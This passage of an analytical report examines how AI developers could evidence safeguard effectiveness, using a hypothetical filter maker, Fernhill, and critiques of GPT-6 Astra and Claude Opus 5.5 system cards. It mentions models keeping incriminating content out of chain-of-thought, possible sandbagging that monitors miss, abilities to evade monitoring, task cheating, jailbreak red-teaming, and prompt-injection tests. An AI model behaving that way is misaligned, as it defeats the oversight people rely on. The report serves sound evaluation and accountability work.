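Someone also has to keep the file up to date. OpenAI maintains a dated change log at the top of its GPT-6 Astra card, and 19 days after publication it used the log to announce that it had misconfigured some health evaluations and was correcting the scores. By November there was a GPT-6.2 Astra with its own card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anyone relying on the September results would need to know which ones still apply.

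Fernhill could add two events that it doesn't control to the expiry conditions already in its claim. The claim would then also expire if an outsider demonstrated a universal jailbreak, or if the monitor started to miss more than one in five of the attacks that staff plant. Without such conditions, Fernhill could keep quoting a result that it knows is out of date.

### Formats that already exist

Fernhill could base part of the file on *STREAM*, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025. *STREAM* sets out what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological evaluations so that a reader can judge how rigorous they were, and includes a three-page template. It covers benchmarks of what a model can do, so Fernhill could follow it when reporting the attempts made with the filter off. To support its claim about what the filter stops, Fernhill would have to add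 the attackers' hours, the successful attacks and the false refusals.

For outside testing, the fullest description of current practice comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers. It describes three jobs that a developer may give to outsiders:

- **Confirmation.** The outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or go through the reasoning from the results to the conclusion.
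- **Robustness.** They test the model with methods of their own, which can include attacking its safeguards.
- **Supplementation.** They lend the developer expertise or staff for its internal tests.

A biologist who wrote some of Fernhill's test questions would be supplementing its work. Fernhill could then truthfully announce that outside experts had taken part, although none had tried to beat the filter. Fernhill should therefore record in the file what the outsiders did.

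The Forum notes that a rerun may need exact prompts, scoring rules and a nearly identical model, which outsiders often can't get. It also notes that a reviewer who only reads documents sees the intended design, not how the safeguard performs under stress. The Forum lists reasoning errors that reviewers look for, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, or assuming that attackers won't find a simple way around a safeguard. The hospital could use that list to check any system card.

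But the Forum describes what its members do or have considered, without setting rules for them. Developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, and the Forum advises giving them "only the minimum information necessary". A regulator would do better to start from full access and make the developer justify each exception. The Forum also says that the field lacks technical standards, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare, and its members are better placed than anyone to fix that.

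Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a format from outside frontier AI. Their method assesses both how an organisation built a system and how the system performs, because they consider either one incomplete evidence by itself. It produces a report from a template modelled on business accounting. They tried the method on a tool that tags business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but they did not try to show that a better process causes better results, and neither tool has to withstand an attacker like Fernhill's. Fernhill could use the report's layout but would still need another source for its attack results.

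### What can stay secret

Parts of the file would help an attacker, so the usual solution is tiered release, in which the public gets a summary while auditors and regulators get the whole file.

Fernhill can sort most items by asking whether publishing them would help someone defeat the filter. It can therefore publish the counts, the hours and the testers' terms, but not the prompts that worked or the score at which the filter blocks an answer. The grading guide is dangerous in itself, because it has to describe what a complete answer about a pathogen contains.

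It is harder to decide whether to publish results for separate kinds of attack. If the filter lets through 0.1 percent of requests in English and 2 percent in Portuguese, attackers could learn from a full breakdown which language to use, but publishing only an average would hide the weakness from everyone else. Fernhill could publish the worst category's rate without naming the category, and give the category names to the auditor.

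Competitors are a weaker reason for secrecy than attackers. A competitor that saw the filter's design might copy it, but it would learn nothing from the failure rate except how well the filter works, which is what Fernhill's customers want to know.

Both companies whose documents appear below already share different amounts of detail with different readers. OpenAI calls its account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that might help attackers. It names only its own Safety Advisory Group and leadership as readers of the internal report, though it did share its biological threat scenarios with selected third parties. The contents list of one Anthropic risk report includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can at least see that something is missing and roughly where.

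With only the summary, the public must trust that the full file exists and matches it, that someone competent has read the file, and that Fernhill made its cuts for security and not to avoid embarrassment. Fernhill can reduce this reliance on trust somewhat by publishing a hash of the full file on the same day, so that nobody can secretly rewrite the file after an accident. The auditor can also sign a statement that the summary is fair and that each cut had a security reason. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of Fernhill, which helps more if the state picked the auditor than if Fernhill shopped around for one.

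### Four packages for the same filter

How much a hospital can conclude depends on which parts of the file it gets. Suppose first that Fernhill sends its testing policy and its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The hospital can conclude that Fernhill has a procedure for testing safeguards and that a certifier found its management system in order. Under the invented pass rates used earlier, this raises the hospital's confidence in the filter by only about four percentage points, and it doesn't show how many attacks get through.

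Fernhill might instead send its system card, which contains the sentence "Outside experts tested our safeguards before release." Fernhill could print this whether the experts failed to beat the filter, beat it in an hour, or only commented on the prompts. The hospital can conclude only that some outsider had some kind of access. The statement is arguably worth less than the certificate, which at least has published criteria and a certifier who will confirm that it is valid. It would be more useful if Fernhill named the experts, because the hospital could then call them.

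Full results, by contrast, let an outsider put an upper bound on the success rate. Suppose the file shows that 300 biologists made ten attempts each against version 7, and that none of the 3,000 attempts produced a complete answer. With the filter off, 240 of 300 attempts produced one, so the testers were capable of it. To check the graders, Fernhill mixed in 50 answers known to be complete, and the graders recognised 48. After the earlier correction for attempts by the same tester, and a small one for the graders' misses, the 95 percent upper bound is about 0.2 percent.

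If Fernhill compiled its file honestly, the hospital can therefore conclude that at most about 1 in 500 attempts by people like these testers would have succeeded against the system Fernhill tested. If Fernhill permanently bans an attacker after ten conversations, that person's chance of getting a complete answer is at most about 2 percent, again assuming the attempts are independent. Fernhill should restate its claim as 1 in 500.

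In the best case, the hospital gets the same results along with evidence from outside the company. A laboratory assigned by the state recruits 30 new testers, who make ten attempts each through ordinary accounts, and none succeeds. Alone, this rerun is weak evidence because it would support only a bound of about 1.9 percent. It is useful for catching a false or outdated file. The laboratory would have about a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one success if the live filter leaked 2 percent of attempts, and about an 80 percent chance if it leaked 1 percent. At the testing costs assumed earlier, the rerun adds around $60,000 to a $600,000 test.

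The hospital's software also confirms that the live model and filter have the same hashes as the tested ones, and an auditor reports that Fernhill's monitor caught 45 of the last 50 planted attacks. The hospital can now conclude that the filter on sale meets the 1 in 500 level against attackers like the testers, and that Fernhill would probably notice if a common attack began to work. The hospital could not reasonably ask for much more before signing a contract. It still can't rule out an attacker with an unpublished method, and someone has to decide whether 1 in 500 is low enough.

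### OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) came out with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and makes seven main statements about the model.

| What OpenAI states | Kind of evidence | Could an outsider check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, so OpenAI tightened isolation, encryption and monitoring | A finding about ability, then process evidence | Not the internal measures |
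| Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | Effectiveness evidence | Partly, by attacking both models in the same way |
| It drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour on 54,000 internal coding tasks | Effectiveness evidence | No, because the tasks are internal |
| OpenAI now monitors all tool use by outside customers for misbehaviour | Process evidence | Partly, since business customers can receive the alerts |
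| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | Effectiveness evidence, and unfavourable | Only with special access |
| It resists prompt injection better and does less damage in office software | Effectiveness evidence | Yes for prompt injection, by hiding instructions in one's own test documents |
| It handles high-risk requests more safely | Effectiveness evidence | Partly, with one's own test conversations |

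Five of the seven are about how well something works, so they go well beyond paperwork. But nearly all of them compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model can improve on its predecessor and still fall short. The full system card gives figures, which need careful reading.

On one set of high-risk biology attacks, Astra refused 97.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent. OpenAI explains that it built the set from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so the gap exaggerates the improvement. It took half of the prompts from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training, a sensible precaution against a score that reflects only the attacks Astra was trained on. Both models ran without the filters that customers get.

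The best outside evidence on biology comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. In OpenAI's test, 99.8 percent of answers to the most severe biology prompts were safe. The two figures don't conflict, because SecureBio used different requests and has noted before that the answers that get through vary widely in risk. Still, a reader learns more from SecureBio's figure, because a named outside organisation chose the requests and the result includes failures.

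OpenAI also reports that four private firms tried to jailbreak the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met its criteria. It describes their access well, explaining that they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, which an ordinary customer can't. But the passage doesn't include the firms' names, hours, attempts or pay, so it is closer to a statement that outside experts tested the safeguards than to full results. OpenAI says it has worked with such firms over several launches, so it could publish how many qualifying jailbreaks the same four found in earlier models. Readers could then better judge how strongly the firms' failure to jailbreak Astra suggests that its safeguards hold.

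One of the seven statements weakens the evidence in another. OpenAI identified misbehaviour on the internal coding tasks by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the two models misbehaved equally often, but the share of misbehaviour visible in the reasoning fell from 80 to 40 percent, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. Other tests in the card, which looked at what the models did, also favour Astra, so this probably isn't the whole explanation, but the halving is weaker evidence of better behaviour than it first appears.

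OpenAI deserves credit for publishing unfavorable findings about monitoring, including that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming on tests. The AI Security Institute, which had limited time, found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. As an outside tester should, the institute also said plainly that it had not tested whether Astra does evade monitors and had not finished testing the model as an agent.

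The card also qualifies the statement that monitoring covers "all" tool use. OpenAI doesn't apply the system to Astra in Chat Completions, an older interface for developers. For some requests through another interface, the system can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation. A hospital that connects through either shouldn't count on that protection. OpenAI also passes on Irregular's report that Astra had no public internet access during Irregular's tests of its hacking abilities. Irregular had written the same in its instructions for the earlier tests in which models reached real companies. A reader should therefore want measurements confirming that Astra had no access this time.

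### Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, begins with an executive summary. These are its main statements about safeguards and outside testing:

| What Anthropic states | Kind of evidence | Could an outsider check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Process evidence | Roughly, by comparing which borderline harmless questions each model blocks |
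| Its cyber safeguards are "comparably robust" to Fable 5.1's | Effectiveness evidence | Partly, by attacking both |
| Anthropic has set a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks | Process evidence | Only the side effect, which is extra false refusals |
| Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Effectiveness evidence | An outsider could refute it with one example but could not confirm it |
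| With production safeguards off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious agent tasks least often of the models tested | Effectiveness evidence, and unfavourable | Not through an ordinary account |
| External testing agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model's AI research abilities | Process evidence, unless the reader can see the results | Only by asking the testers |

The low refusal rate makes the other statements more important. If the model refuses fewer malicious requests, the filters around it have to stop more of them, and the case for releasing it depends more on those filters being as good as Fable 5.1's.

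"Comparably robust" describes one model relative to another, so a reader needs the other model's figure. A reader can start with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier. Relative claims can also allow robustness to decline over several releases. If "comparable" allows 20 percent more successful attacks each time, five releases in a row could each be comparable to the one before, yet the success rate would rise to about 2.5 times its starting value. A fixed level, such as Fernhill's 1 in 500, prevents this.

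Anthropic made another relative claim in November. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company considers its safeguards just as robust. Both claims can be true. In the earlier example, only one blocked conversation in 500 came from an attacker, so Fernhill could halve its blocks while stopping every attacker or none, and the total would look almost the same. Customers can see the drop in blocks for themselves, but checking robustness requires separate evidence from attacks.

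The card's summary cites Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. Reusing an assessment is reasonable if the new model can do no more than the old one. But Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, and Mythos 5.1 came out in September, after the report. A reader should check whether the body of the card argues that the report's conclusion still holds.

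An outsider has already read an earlier card in this way. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic skipped a new risk report for that model, reasoning that it was no more capable than Mythos Preview. The essay argues that the card was in places more reassuring than its evidence allowed, partly because the "very low" risk verdict relied on behavioural measures of doubtful validity. It also argues that Anthropic gave too little attention to a decline in the model's resistance to attacks while using a computer, though it does not claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe. These criticisms required no special access, because Anthropic had published both its reasoning and an unfavourable result.

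Gray Swan's public tracker covers both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and its first results put them among the models least likely to cheat on a task, with rates between 0.7 and 9.5 percent. These results are independent evidence of effectiveness, but they cover only cheating. For jailbreaks, OpenAI and Anthropic each report that their testers found none serious enough to meet a severity standard. Each company could make that result far more useful, without helping attackers, by publishing how many hours its testers spent and how often the same testers had jailbroken an earlier model.
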